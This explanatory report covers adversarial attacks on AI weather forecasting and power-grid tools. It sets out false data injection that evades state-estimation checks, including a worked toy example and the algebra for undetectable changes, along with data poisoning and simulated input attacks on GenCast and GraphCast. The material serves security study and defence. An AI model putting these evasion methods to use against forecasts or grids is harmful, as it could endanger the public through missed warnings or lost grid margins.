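# Attacks on AI used for weather warnings and power grids, and the harm their failure could cause

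## How weather warnings are made, how grids are run, and what AI does in each

Weather services and electricity grid operators both depend on predictions, and both now make some of them with machine learning, meaning programs that find patterns in past data instead of following rules a person wrote. Weather services use these programs to forecast storms, and grid operators use them mostly to estimate electricity demand over the coming hours. The programs can be wrong by accident, but someone could also mislead them on purpose, so that a hurricane warning comes too late or a control room prepares for the wrong level of demand. Almost all the evidence that this could work comes from simulation. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for a European Union programme, reports that nobody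 has observed such an attack on a forecasting system in operation. The harm that could result is much better documented, because ordinary hacking and system failures have already caused false alarms, missed warnings and blackouts.

How much damage a misled program could do depends on its role. It may make decisions that take effect unless somebody steps in, it may only advise a person who decides, or it may be on trial, with nothing yet depending on its output.

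### One storm, from measurement to alert

An early-warning system is the series of steps from measurements to a forecast, a decision, and an alert that reaches people. For Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore near Destin in the Florida Panhandle on 9 October 2026, all of these steps took place within about a week.

Weather forecasting starts with measurements. Most come from satellites, and ground stations, ships, buoys, airliners and weather balloons add direct readings of pressure, wind, temperature and humidity. Aircraft crews also survey hurricanes. WWNO's *Isaias makes landfall as Category 2 hurricane near Destin; widespread impacts continue* (2026) describes Air Force Reserve crews flying into Isaias to collect data for forecasters. Even so, most of the atmosphere has no instrument in it at any given moment, and every instrument has some error.

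Data assimilation deals with both problems. It takes a recent short-range forecast as a first guess at the present state of the atmosphere and corrects that guess with the new measurements, giving more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error. For a single number the rule is short:

analysis = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K = (forecast error)² ÷ [(forecast error)² + (measurement error)²]

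In an invented example, the last forecast put the pressure at a storm's centre at 985 millibars, with a typical error of 3, and an aircraft now measures 979, with a typical error of 1. K, the weight given to the new measurement, is then 9 ÷ 10, and the corrected value is 979.6. Real systems correct millions of values together, and a reading in one place also shifts the estimates for its surroundings. Meteorologists call the result the analysis, and every forecast starts from it. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that produces global forecasts, the physics-based system does this step. In May, ECMWF upgraded it to estimate air, ocean and sea ice together (ECMWF, 2026).

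A forecast model then carries the analysis forward in time, a step that AI has changed significantly. A physics-based model solves equations for the atmosphere and needs a supercomputer for each run. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes. Wallace Hogsett of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that most current AI models learn from reanalyses, which are global reconstructions of several decades of weather. Lang and Magnusson write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the model learns during training to get from one analysis to the next. To make a forecast, it starts from today's analysis, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the step from each new prediction until it reaches the end of the forecast.

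The main advantage of AI weather models is that they need far less computing. A 16-day forecast from the AI version of the main American global model takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the conventional version needs, according to TechSpot. This matters because small errors in the starting state grow, so forecasters want many forecasts from slightly different starts or random draws. They call such a set an ensemble and use its spread to measure uncertainty. Google DeepMind, the AI company whose model the NHC uses, can produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm.

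AI weather models still depend on older, physics-based systems. ECMWF's own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), starts from the analysis that the physics-based system produces. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF prepared its May 2026 upgrade, the first version of AIFS did noticeably worse from the new analysis, with errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger. Nobody had tampered with anything, and the new analysis was supposed to be better, but the model had learned from data with different statistical properties. Further training on samples of the new analysis removed the problem, apart from a small loss in the Arctic.

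AIFS has been operational since 2025, which at ECMWF means that its forecasts are openly available and come with round-the-clock support. Its second version went live on 12 May 2026, as a single forecast and as an ensemble. It also predicts ocean waves, with errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's. ECMWF offers its AI and physics-based forecasts side by side as guidance for national weather services, which choose what to use.

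The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, put three AI-based models into operation in December 2025. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* gives the agency's description of them. AIGFS makes a single global forecast. AIGEFS makes an ensemble, which in early results stayed skilful 18 to 24 hours longer than the conventional one. HGEFS combines the AI ensemble with the physics-based ensemble, and in NOAA's initial tests it outperformed either ensemble alone. That result fits Hogsett's point that the two kinds of model make different errors, so a forecaster gains by having both. The gain from adding one AI model to another may be smaller, since NOAA built AIGFS by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS)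 Applications*).

AI has been adopted more cautiously for thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods, where the warning may come an hour ahead and the danger may cover a few streets. On 3 November 2026 NOAA introduced a conventional numerical model for short-range forecasts in North America, which works on a 3-kilometre grid and updates every hour. The agency's AI counterpart is on trial, and NOAA's *HRRRCast* page places it within an experimental project. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* describes AI prediction at the weather service as at an early stage and sometimes limited in extreme weather.

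Human forecasters receive all of this as what they call guidance. The National Hurricane Center brought AI models into its operations in late June 2025, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In July 2026, with a tropical depression heading for the Gulf coast, the center moved its predicted track slightly north. Its written discussion explained that the new track was a blend of DeepMind's track and a consensus aid, which is an average of several models. During 2026 the center also added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, so a forecaster who follows one of those averages now partly follows DeepMind's model without having to decide to.

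The National Hurricane Center (NHC) openly relied on DeepMind's model to forecast Isaias. The model had indicated a possible cyclone a week before one formed. The NHC's first advisory, issued on Tuesday 6 October before the storm had a name, predicted a Category 2 hurricane. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that many physics-based models were then shifting between outcomes, mostly a weaker storm on a different track, and that the forecasters stayed close to DeepMind's prediction instead. The center's director, Michael Brennan, explained that the AI models changed less from one run to the next and had been reliable so far. Isaias briefly reached Category 3 at sea and made landfall as a Category 2 with winds of 105 miles per hour, so the first advisory slightly underestimated the storm's peak but correctly predicted its category at landfall.

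One storm proves little about the model's overall skill, and people at the NHC are careful about generalizing. CIRA (2026), a weather research institute at Colorado State University that works with the center, found that DeepMind's forecasts of track and intensity beat most of the available guidance in the North Atlantic in 2025. In the eastern Pacific, they did so for track but only matched a simple consensus for intensity. KSL reports that by some measures the model outperformed the human forecasters over the Atlantic season. Hogsett says the official forecast is more skilful than any single model over many storms. Both can be true, because the result depends on the measure and the storms counted. For the risk of manipulation, it matters more that experienced forecasters were willing to give one model so much weight on a day when the others disagreed with it.

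Public officials then act on the official forecast. By Wednesday a hurricane warning covered the coast from Ocean Springs in Mississippi to the Florida Panhandle, and the governors of Florida and Alabama had declared emergencies in dozens of counties, according to CBS News' *Isaias becomes first hurricane of 2026 Atlantic season, threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026). Several counties then ordered people out of exposed coastal areas, while Dauphin Island in Alabama only encouraged its residents to leave, according to Ynet's *First hurricane to hit US in two years* (2026). On the night of landfall, WWNO asked people to leave weather alerts on because tornadoes were possible while they slept.

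People made all of these decisions, so AI is not the decision-maker at the alert stage. But a county official has no practical way to check which model the forecast relied on. If the forecasters trust a model that is wrong, its error reaches the county in the NHC's official forecast.

### One hour in a grid control room

Grid operators have less time to deliberate than weather forecasters do. Power plants have to produce what customers use, second by second. When they produce too little, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its set value (60 cycles per second in North America), and if it falls far enough, equipment starts to disconnect itself. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) keeps supply and demand in balance for about 90% of the state's load. It serves more than 27 million customers from about 1,250 generating units, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence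 and Machine Learning* (2025). *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the control room's work as a sequence of collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid, forecasting, scheduling and dispatching.

Take the hour before the evening peak on a cold day. Meters across the network send in voltages and power flows every few seconds. Some readings arrive late, some are slightly off, and some places have no meter. State estimation turns these imperfect readings into one consistent picture of the grid. The computer looks for the set of voltages, call it *x*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

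sum over all meters of [(reading − the value that *x* implies for that meter) ÷ the meter's usual error]²

This is similar to data assimilation. A good meter gets more weight than a poor one, and a reading that fits badly with all the others can be spotted by the large difference between it and the estimate. Every later step in the hour depends on this estimate. The method is decades old and involves no learning, but vendors are now building AI into the monitoring and management software around it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes an analysis of their progress, with capabilities that vary from one platform to another.

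Grid operators also use weather forecasts to predict demand, which depends on heat and cold, and the output of turbines and solar panels, which depends on wind and cloud. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that a typical winter peak in Texas was 57 gigawatts and an extreme one 67, but demand reached 69 in the freeze of February 2021. A forecast that missed the cold would have missed demand equal to a fifth of a typical winter peak. A wrong weather forecast can therefore cause problems for a control room even when all its software works perfectly.

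Machine learning is most clearly in use in demand forecasting. Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec, the public utility of the Canadian province, began using deep neural networks to forecast demand in October 2023, after five years of research. It kept two older models running alongside them so that staff can investigate any large disagreement. On 22 May 2024, during a heatwave, the oldest model forecast the usual drop in demand, but the drop did not come and an operator had to intervene. The model that failed was a conventional one, which matters when judging whether AI makes a grid more fragile.

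ERCOT's 2025 review lists only two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The other flags unusual spikes and gaps in market prices. Neither sets the output of a power plant. The review describes better demand forecasts, faster advice to operators and help with dispatch as opportunities, not current uses. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, is also cautious. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its staff set out five needs that a company must meet before AI can work and last, and warned against expecting the full benefit overnight.

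The control room's software uses an estimate of the grid's current state and a forecast of the next hour to work out the dispatch, meaning how much each plant should produce. This calculation, called optimal power flow, finds the cheapest dispatch that meets demand and keeps every line and voltage within its limits. The N-1 rule complicates the calculation by requiring that the grid keep working after the loss of any single component.

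A made-up town shows how the N-1 rule raises the cost of power but guards against cascading failures. The town uses 300 megawatts. A distant plant can supply power for $20 per megawatt-hour over two identical lines, each with a limit of 200 megawatts, and a plant in town charges $60. The cheapest option is to bring in all 300 megawatts, 150 on each line, for $6,000 an hour. If one line then fails, the other has to carry 300 megawatts, 50% more than its limit, and may fail too. A cascading failure starts this way, with each lost component overloading or disabling others. Under the N-1 rule, the operator brings in only 200 megawatts, which one line could carry alone, and takes the other 100 from the plant in town, which raises the total cost to $10,000 an hour.

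If the demand forecast is 50 megawatts too low, the operator prepares the town's plant for 50 megawatts instead of 100. That evening, the missing power comes in over the lines, which then carry 250 megawatts in all. The lights stay on and no line is over its limit, but the town has lost its margin, and the next line failure could black it out. Most forecast errors on a grid do no visible harm until something else goes wrong, and operators hold reserve plants ready to cover them.

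Checking the N-1 rule on a real network takes a great deal of computing. ERCOT's generators alone make about 1,250 cases, and checking every pair of them would mean about 780,000. Researchers hope that AI can approximate these calculations quickly. At a conference in November 2026, an Argonne manager said that a model built by Argonne and other US national laboratories did grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, 2026). He was describing demonstration projects, and the figure does not measure how often the model is wrong.

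Reinforcement-learning agents are further from use. These programs learn by trial and reward which action to take, usually in a simulated grid, and might reroute power around an overloaded line or set the output of batteries. ERCOT describes the technique as something the power industry can use, but does not list it among its own current tools. Dispatch in Texas is highly automated, with new instructions sent to power plants every five minutes, but the program behind them uses conventional optimisation. This automation matters for security because a learned forecast that feeds directly into an automatic calculation has more influence than one a person reads first, even if neither formally makes the decision.

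Language models are also emerging as assistants for control room operators. Ordinary bad weather can set off a flood of alarms, and Choi's laboratory, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has built an AI tool to help operators interpret them. ERCOT considers such models promising as support under expert oversight but too unreliable for critical tasks, partly because their answers are probabilistic.

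### What an attack on a learning system means

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider or insider could influence it. Much of it, such as passwords, networks and staff, is the same for any computer system. Machine learning also makes some new attacks possible, which researchers classify by what the attacker changes and what the attacker knows.

An evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained model while it is in use. The European Union's AI Act, which Mahendran and colleagues quote, describes such inputs as "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". For example, an attacker could falsify the temperatures fed into a demand forecast, so that a sound model predicts the demand of a mild evening during a frost. Some evasion attacks use an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that the attacker has calculated to push the output the wrong way. It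 can distort the output far more than a random error of the same size. Grid engineers use the term false data injection for the falsification of meter readings sent to a control room, whether or not AI is involved.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. For example, an attacker might break into a utility's archive and lower the recorded demand on cold days. A model trained on this archive would then underestimate demand in cold weather, even when its current temperature readings are correct. The attacker has to wait, because the change has no effect until someone trains a new model on the altered data.

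The attacker's knowledge matters as much as access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change to the input would do the most damage. Attackers can sometimes get these parameters without a break-in. ECMWF, for example, publishes AIFS for anyone to download, so an attacker can study the actual model, though independent researchers can also look for its weaknesses and may find them first. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs and has to infer its behaviour from them. A customer who buys demand forecasts from a private company and sees only the numbers sent each hour would be in this position.

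Mahendran and colleagues, like many meteorologists, use "black box" in a second sense, to describe a model when people cannot follow how it produces its output. Even the people who built AIFS cannot do this, so AIFS is a black box in that sense, although an attacker who has downloaded it has white-box access.

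## What analysis shows about entry points and undetected errors

An attacker could cause a wrong warning or a wrong dispatch without touching the AI, by falsifying readings, stealing a login or altering a screen. These attacks could work whether or not the system uses a learned model. Eos' *The AI Revolution in Weather Forecasting Is Here* divides weather forecasting into five steps, ending with communication to the public, and AI could be used in each. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) divides grids into the power equipment, the sensors and controls attached to it, and the networks and software that move and use the data. The table follows both chains from the instrument to the public.

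| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | What could go wrong | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Physical access to a weather station or substation meter, or control of a satellite | The forecast starts from a false atmosphere, or the control room sees false voltages and flows | Weather: comparison with nearby readings and the last forecast. Grid: the error check in state estimation |
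| Data transmission | A position in the network, or in the computers that collect the readings | The same errors, possibly at many instruments at once, or no data at all | Encryption and authentication where operators have installed them, then the same comparisons |
| Training data | The ability to change an archive before somebody trains a model on it | The model learns a false pattern, perhaps only for rare conditions such as extreme cold | Tests on past cases, which are weak if those cases come from the same archive |
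| Model files and suppliers | A role inside the developer or supplier, or control of the place from which users download the model | An altered model behaves normally except in conditions the attacker chose | Trials before a new version goes live, and an older model running beside it |
| Model inputs | The ability to change the analysis, or a demand model's temperatures, after the earlier checks | A sound model gives a wrong forecast | Access controls and simple limits on plausible values |
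| Forecast outputs | Write access to the files or feeds that deliver the forecast | A correct forecast arrives altered | Comparison with other models and with the weather or demand that follows |
| Operator displays | Access inside the forecast office or control room | Staff see a weaker storm or a calm grid and do not act | Separate displays, and calls to colleagues, plants and neighbouring operators |
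| Alert channels | Credentials or equipment that can send public alerts | A false alarm, or silence during a real emergency | Login controls, other channels and public corrections |

Most of the statistical checks come early in the chain. An attacker who alters a thermometer's readings has to get past a comparison with neighbouring thermometers. Altering the finished forecast avoids that comparison but requires access deep inside an organisation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, also count the hardware and software on which models run as an entry point, because an attacker who controls the machine can make a sound model give a false answer even when its inputs are sound.

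Zhang and colleagues also explain why a grid is harder to attack than an image classifier. A doctored photograph only has to look right to a person, but doctored grid data must also obey the laws of electricity closely enough to pass software that checks for bad readings. How hard that is depends on what the software compares.

### False readings that agree with each other

State estimation includes a defence against bad readings. The software finds the grid state that best fits all the meter readings, divides each remaining mismatch by that meter's usual error, and adds up the squares of the results. If the total is above a threshold, at least one reading is probably wrong. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary small meter errors rarely push the total above it.

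Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that false readings pass this check if they agree with the other readings, because the check only measures whether the readings agree.

In a simple example, two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts into a town. Each line has a meter, and a third meter reads the total, 100. Each meter is usually accurate to within 1 megawatt. An attacker raises the first reading to 70. No pair of flows fits all three readings, because 70 and 40 make 110. The closest fit is 66.7 and 36.7, which misses each reading by 3.3, and the squares of these errors add up to 33. Without tampering, that sum would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so the check catches the change. It cannot identify the false meter, though, because all three readings miss by the same amount.

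Then the attacker also raises the sum to 110. The total mismatch for the readings 70, 40 and 110 is zero, as it was for the untampered readings. Operators in the control room now believe the first line carries 10 megawatts more than it does.

The general proof takes one line of algebra. Write *z* for the list of readings, *x* for the unknown state, and *H* for the table of numbers that gives what each meter should read in any state. The best estimate is *x̂*, and the mismatch is *z* − *Hx̂*. The attacker picks a false change *c* to the state and adds *Hc* to the readings, so that each meter moves by exactly what that change would have caused. The estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new mismatch is

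(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old one. In the toy case, *c* is "10 more on the first line, nothing on the second", and *Hc* is 10, 0 and 10. Honest measurement noise makes no difference, because it cancels too. If the original readings pass the check, the false ones pass as well, however large the change.

Even an attacker who can reach only one meter can change its reading slightly without exceeding the threshold. In the toy case, raising only the first reading by about 3 megawatts keeps the total mismatch below 3.8. In practice, noise would account for part of the allowed mismatch.

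If the attacker cannot alter two of the three meters, they can no longer introduce an undetected error. Any two will do, because each pair is independent, meaning that neither reading can be calculated from the other. Together they determine both flows, so any change to the third reading shows up as a mismatch. On a full network, complete protection takes as many independent secure meters as there are unknowns, which makes it a large job in practice.

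An attack on one part of a network can be much smaller than that. Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test networks with 9 to 300 buses. A bus is a point where lines, power plants or customers connect. The largest network had 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker had to tamper with only 10 of them to plant a chosen error in one unknown. The number is low because a change at one bus directly affects only the meters close to it.

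### What the attacker has to know and control

The 2009 paper acknowledges that the attacker must know *H*, which means knowing how the network connects and the electrical properties of its lines, and must be able to change the right meters together. Even so, it warns that undetected errors could grow in later calculations and lead to blackouts over large areas.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more cautious in a longer version published two years later under the same title. They note that a network's configuration changes often, through planned maintenance and unexpected failures, and that the current configuration is normally available only in well-protected control centres. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might notice something odd, and the effect of an attack depends on how the control room uses the estimate.

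The proof is also limited by its use of the DC model, a simplification in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) between its two ends. The fuller AC model drops this proportionality and includes voltage size and reactive power, so false readings that fit the DC equations perfectly may not fit the AC ones. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) concludes that an attacker who plans with the DC model is more likely to trigger an alarm. An attacker who knows the operator's estimate of the grid's state can still get past an AC check, but that estimate is hard to obtain.

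Much of the later research examines whether an attacker could do without the network's plans. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) describes an attacker who learns from past readings which combinations normally occur together, and hides the false change among them. It also describes a different attack, in which false readings mislead the software into discarding correct ones. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (Higgins, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to AC state estimation, with an attacker who works out the network's layout from measured power flows. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) notes that several of the data-driven techniques it covers are valid only when the errors in the readings are simple random noise. A real archive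 may also contain gaps and readings from faulty meters.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, argue that the blind spot comes from the check itself, not from any particular attack. The check measures only the mismatch between the readings and a physically possible set of readings. An attacker who moves from one possible set to another therefore does not raise the mismatch, including under the AC model. They demonstrated this on networks of 14 to 200 buses, using readings simulated from real consumption patterns.

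Their argument also applies to newer detectors that use machine learning. Many of these learn what consistent readings look like and raise an alarm when new readings are hard to reconstruct. This is another form of the same test, so machine learning alone does not enable these detectors to catch the errors that the test misses.

The second paper, *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), identifies what a fully informed attacker must know. In the DC model, the protection comes from loops in the network. Take a triangle of identical lines joining A, B and C. If 60 megawatts flow from A to B and 40 from B to C, then 100 must flow from A to C, because the angle differences have to add up. Operators can therefore check the meter readings around a loop against each other, as with the three meters in the toy case. Li and colleagues prove that an attacker can construct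 every undetectable attack if and only if they know the loops and the relative properties of the lines in them.

They found a workable method for learning it from past readings alone in the DC model. Under the AC model, they call it "almost impossible" to work out the loops correctly without a plan of the network. This is compatible with the result from Xiao and Weng, who are also coauthors here, because an attacker who cannot recover every undetectable change might still find one, and one may be enough.

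Attackers can manage with limited knowledge of the grid more easily than with limited access to its meters. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that every bus has a sensor and that the attacker can write to all of them. Outsiders rarely have that much access. To avoid detection, the readings they change must agree with the ones they cannot, so each uncompromised meter in the affected area reduces their options. The study instead models an attacker with access to only some of the sensors and no inside information.

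### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

A false estimate causes physical harm only if it leads the control room to run power plants in a way that endangers the real network. The most detailed challenge to the 2009 warning concerns this step. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on an artificial 2,000-bus network laid out across Texas, with software that enforces the N-1 rule.

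Researchers first considered an attacker who assumes, as earlier studies had, that the control software uses a simple cheapest-dispatch calculation. The target was a transformer loaded to 77% of its limit. The attacker's calculation predicted an overload, but the real flow did not change, because the software applied additional constraints and the false readings affected none of the constraints that mattered.

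Chu and colleagues then assumed the attacker knew everything, including the control centre's data, settings and methods. They found 25 lines that would come close to their limits if another component failed, and designed attacks against each. In 8 of the 25 cases, the false readings led to a dispatch that would overload the line after that failure, mostly by less than 10%. No line went over its limit while the network was intact. The team also attacked the five most heavily loaded lines, using false demand figures that differed by up to 90% from the true values, and still found no immediate overload.

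The attack required extensive access, which in one example meant supplying false values at 250 buses and controlling the meters at more than 800, about two-fifths of the network. Chu and colleagues add that an attacker able to cause the necessary line failure could trip several lines instead, without using false data.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few altered meters can black out a well-run grid, but the attack could still do harm. In one case the operator's software showed no problem when the next failure would have pushed a line 12% over its limit. As in the two-line town, the grid was still supplying power but had lost its safety margin. An attacker would not have to cause the next failure, since a storm could also bring down a line. Chu and colleagues also studied only overloads, on one artificial network that met the N-1 rule before the attack.

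AI tools that use the results of state estimation inherit its errors. If the estimate is false, a model that predicts overloads could give an answer that is right for the estimate but wrong for the real grid. Nobody would have attacked the model itself, and testing it would not reveal the problem.

### Two kinds of sensitivity in a weather forecast

Weather services face a similar problem with false measurements, complicated by the way small differences in the atmosphere grow. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere grow apart until they have no more in common than any two days of the same season. This is the "butterfly effect" that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous. If an error doubled every two days, for example, a temperature error of 0.1 degrees would become 3.2 degrees after ten days. A good model has to reproduce this growth, so its forecast can change a lot after a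 small change in the starting state without being defective.

An adversarial perturbation exploits the difference between random and coordinated changes. Suppose a wind forecast for one city depends on a million input values, and a tiny change to any one of them shifts the forecast by 0.00001 metres per second, up or down. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, and the forecast shifts by about 0.01 metres per second. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add up, the forecast shifts by 10 metres per second. Real models are more complicated, but the example shows why a model can cope well with ordinary instrument noise and still respond strongly to a calculated pattern of the same size.

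Neural networks make the right pattern of input changes easier to find. The software that trains a network already calculates how each number inside it affects the result, and an attacker with a copy of the model can use the same calculation to find how each input affects the result.

The two kinds of sensitivity can overlap. A calculated change might alter the forecast in the same way that the changed starting state would have altered the real weather, in which case even a perfect model would produce a wrong forecast. Or the model may respond to a pattern that would make no difference in nature, in which case the error comes from the model itself. If defenders check the forecast with a second model that starts from the same false data, they can detect only the second type of error.

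*Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) offers some evidence that the models' own faults play a part. To study extreme tropical cyclones, Froelich and Engelke calculated changes to the starting state for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI weather model. The changes controlled the storms' tracks effectively, but the resulting storms lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, pressure patterns and wind, and were even more blurred than the model's normal forecasts. A real atmosphere would not produce such storms. The evidence is ambiguous, however, because models of this kind blur intense storms even without interference.

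### Whether physics-based models could be steered too

An attacker could in principle target physics-based forecast models in the same way as AI models, because they also have millions of inputs and reproduce the same natural error growth. Meteorologists have calculated for decades which small changes to the starting state grow fastest, and ECMWF has used such changes to create the members of its physics-based ensemble. The calculation needs a companion program that traces a forecast's sensitivities back to its starting state, and some weather centres already have one for data assimilation.

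In practice, an attacker would face more obstacles. Each run needs a supercomputer, and the companion programs usually simplify processes such as cloud formation, with results that become less reliable as the forecast gets longer. The equations also limit the effect of a false pattern, because if its winds and pressures do not fit together, much of the disturbance may disperse as waves in the first hours.

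Froelich and Engelke studied GraphCast, and Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, another Google DeepMind model. Neither study measured how much safer physics-based models are. That would require testing the same attack, under the same limits, on a physics-based model. Until someone does so, the case that AI models are easier to manipulate rests mainly on the resources and access an attack requires.

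### Why assimilation filters bad data

Measurements normally go through quality control and data assimilation before any forecast starts, whether AI or physics-based. Imgrund and colleagues describe two main types of quality rule. The first checks whether a reading fits with nearby and earlier readings, and the second checks whether it is reasonably close to the best existing estimate. Assimilation then combines the accepted readings with the last short-range forecast.

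In a hypothetical example of this check, the last forecast for a weather station's location is 10 degrees, and the forecast and the station each have a typical error of 1 degree. Untampered readings would typically differ from the forecast by about 1.4 degrees. If an attacker changes the station's reading to 16, the difference is more than four times the typical one, and the software rejects the reading. A false reading of 12 is close enough to the forecast to be accepted. Because the forecast and the station have equal errors, the software weights them equally and the analysis moves to 11, half as far as the attacker wanted.

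Correct readings from nearby stations reduce the effect further. If nine other equally accurate stations nearby all read 10, the same false reading moves the analysis by less than 0.2 degrees. But if all ten stations report 12, the analysis moves by 1.8 degrees, and comparing the stations doesn't reveal the error because they agree. As on the grid, the check works much better against isolated false readings than against coordinated ones.

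The simple grid check compares only readings taken at the same moment. Weather services have an advantage because assimilation also compares readings with a forecast based on earlier data. In the toy case, operators who knew that the flow had been 60 a few seconds earlier might at least ask why it had jumped to 70. But using earlier data can also help an attacker. If the lone station keeps reporting 12 and nothing else corrects it, the error enters the next short-range forecast, and the analysis moves from 11 to 11.5 to 11.75. Imgrund and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could spread small changes over time in this way, but they did not test it.

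Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather centres assimilate, according to Imgrund and colleagues, so neighbouring readings may come from the same instrument, and whoever controls it can make them agree. Several governments operate almost a hundred weather satellites between them, and an operator could also falsify its own data. The other satellites still provide a check, because a satellite in polar orbit covers the whole Earth about every 12 hours.

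The attack that Imgrund and colleagues simulated did not have to pass through this filter, because they altered the finished analysis rather than the raw measurements. To keep the test realistic, they allowed only small changes with no overall bias, which they argue ordinary uncertainty in the analysis would hide. That limit on the size of the changes is reasonable, but it does not establish that someone with one satellite could produce the required pattern, since assimilation would mix the false readings with other readings and spread the effect of each one over the surrounding area.

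### Forecasting directly from observations

Some researchers, including scientists at ECMWF, are exploring models that learn to forecast directly from raw observations, without a separate assimilation step. This could make forecasts faster and cheaper, and AI models would no longer depend on an analysis from a physics-based system.

Forecasting directly from raw observations would also remove the step in which software compares each reading with a physical forecast and gives it a weight that engineers can inspect. A model trained on raw observations may learn to discount unreliable instruments, but only from the kinds of error in its training data, which are mostly accidental. Its treatment of a suspicious reading would depend on millions of parameters, making it harder to inspect. Unless developers made the model produce an analysis as well, forecasters would also lose that picture of the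 present weather, which they can check against what they see outside.

Such a model would make an attacker's calculation more direct because, as Imgrund and colleagues point out, it would show how each observation affects the forecast. The attacker could then work out which false readings to send from the instruments within reach, without guessing how assimilation would transform them. Weather services could still run their quality rules before the model, but those rules are designed to catch broken instruments, and a false reading small enough to pass them would go straight into the forecast.

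## Simulated attacks on AI weather models

Quality control and data assimilation make it hard to get a chosen false pattern into the analysis. Several research groups have tested how AI weather models respond if such a pattern is already there. They ran published models on archived weather and altered the starting state by calculation. The forecasts were easy to steer, in one case with changes far smaller than the errors any analysis already contains. It is much less clear that somebody could make the same changes to the starting state of a real forecast.

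### Forecasting a disaster that isn't coming

Imgrund and colleagues ran the broadest of these experiments, on GenCast. GenCast makes each forecast by refining random noise in 40 steps, and it makes an ensemble by repeating this with new noise. This makes it harder to attack than a model that always gives the same answer, because a change to the input that works with one random draw may fail with the next. Tracing the effect of each input back through all 40 steps would also take too much computing. Imgrund and colleagues therefore approximated the process with far fewer steps, and repeated the calculation with new draws so that the result did not depend on one lucky draw.

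The simulated attacker has white-box access to the model and can alter its inputs directly. The inputs are two maps of the atmosphere, 12 hours apart. Each map covers 65,160 points on a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator) and holds more than 5 million values. The researchers chose 100 targets at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and picked a random time in 2022 for each. For each target, they tried to make the model falsely forecast extreme wind, temperature and rain by altering the inputs from two days earlier. They measured how far this moved the median of five ensemble members.

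A false extreme counted only if it exceeded a high threshold. To set it, the team found the largest departure from normal for the time of year, for every place and year in the archive. They took the level that only 1% of those yearly largest departures exceed and averaged it over the globe, so the same threshold applied in Ho Chi Minh City, where temperatures vary little, and in Leipzig, where they vary a lot.

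Imgrund and colleagues limited the size of the attacker's changes but not the number of measurements changed. The tampering could increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the typical error of the short-range forecast that assimilation uses as its first guess. They reasoned that about 100 satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error, and they set the limit well below that. The paper's abstract instead describes changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which wrongly suggests that the attacker leaves nearly all values alone.

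Even then, "increase the noise" has two possible meanings. Suppose the first guess is typically wrong by 1 degree. If the false changes have a typical size of 0.25% of that, they are 0.0025 degrees. But if the total noise may grow from 1 to 1.0025 degrees, the changes can be about 0.07 degrees, because independent errors add as squares:

1² + 0.07² ≈ 1.0025²

Either size would be lost among the ordinary errors if the changes were random instead of coordinated.

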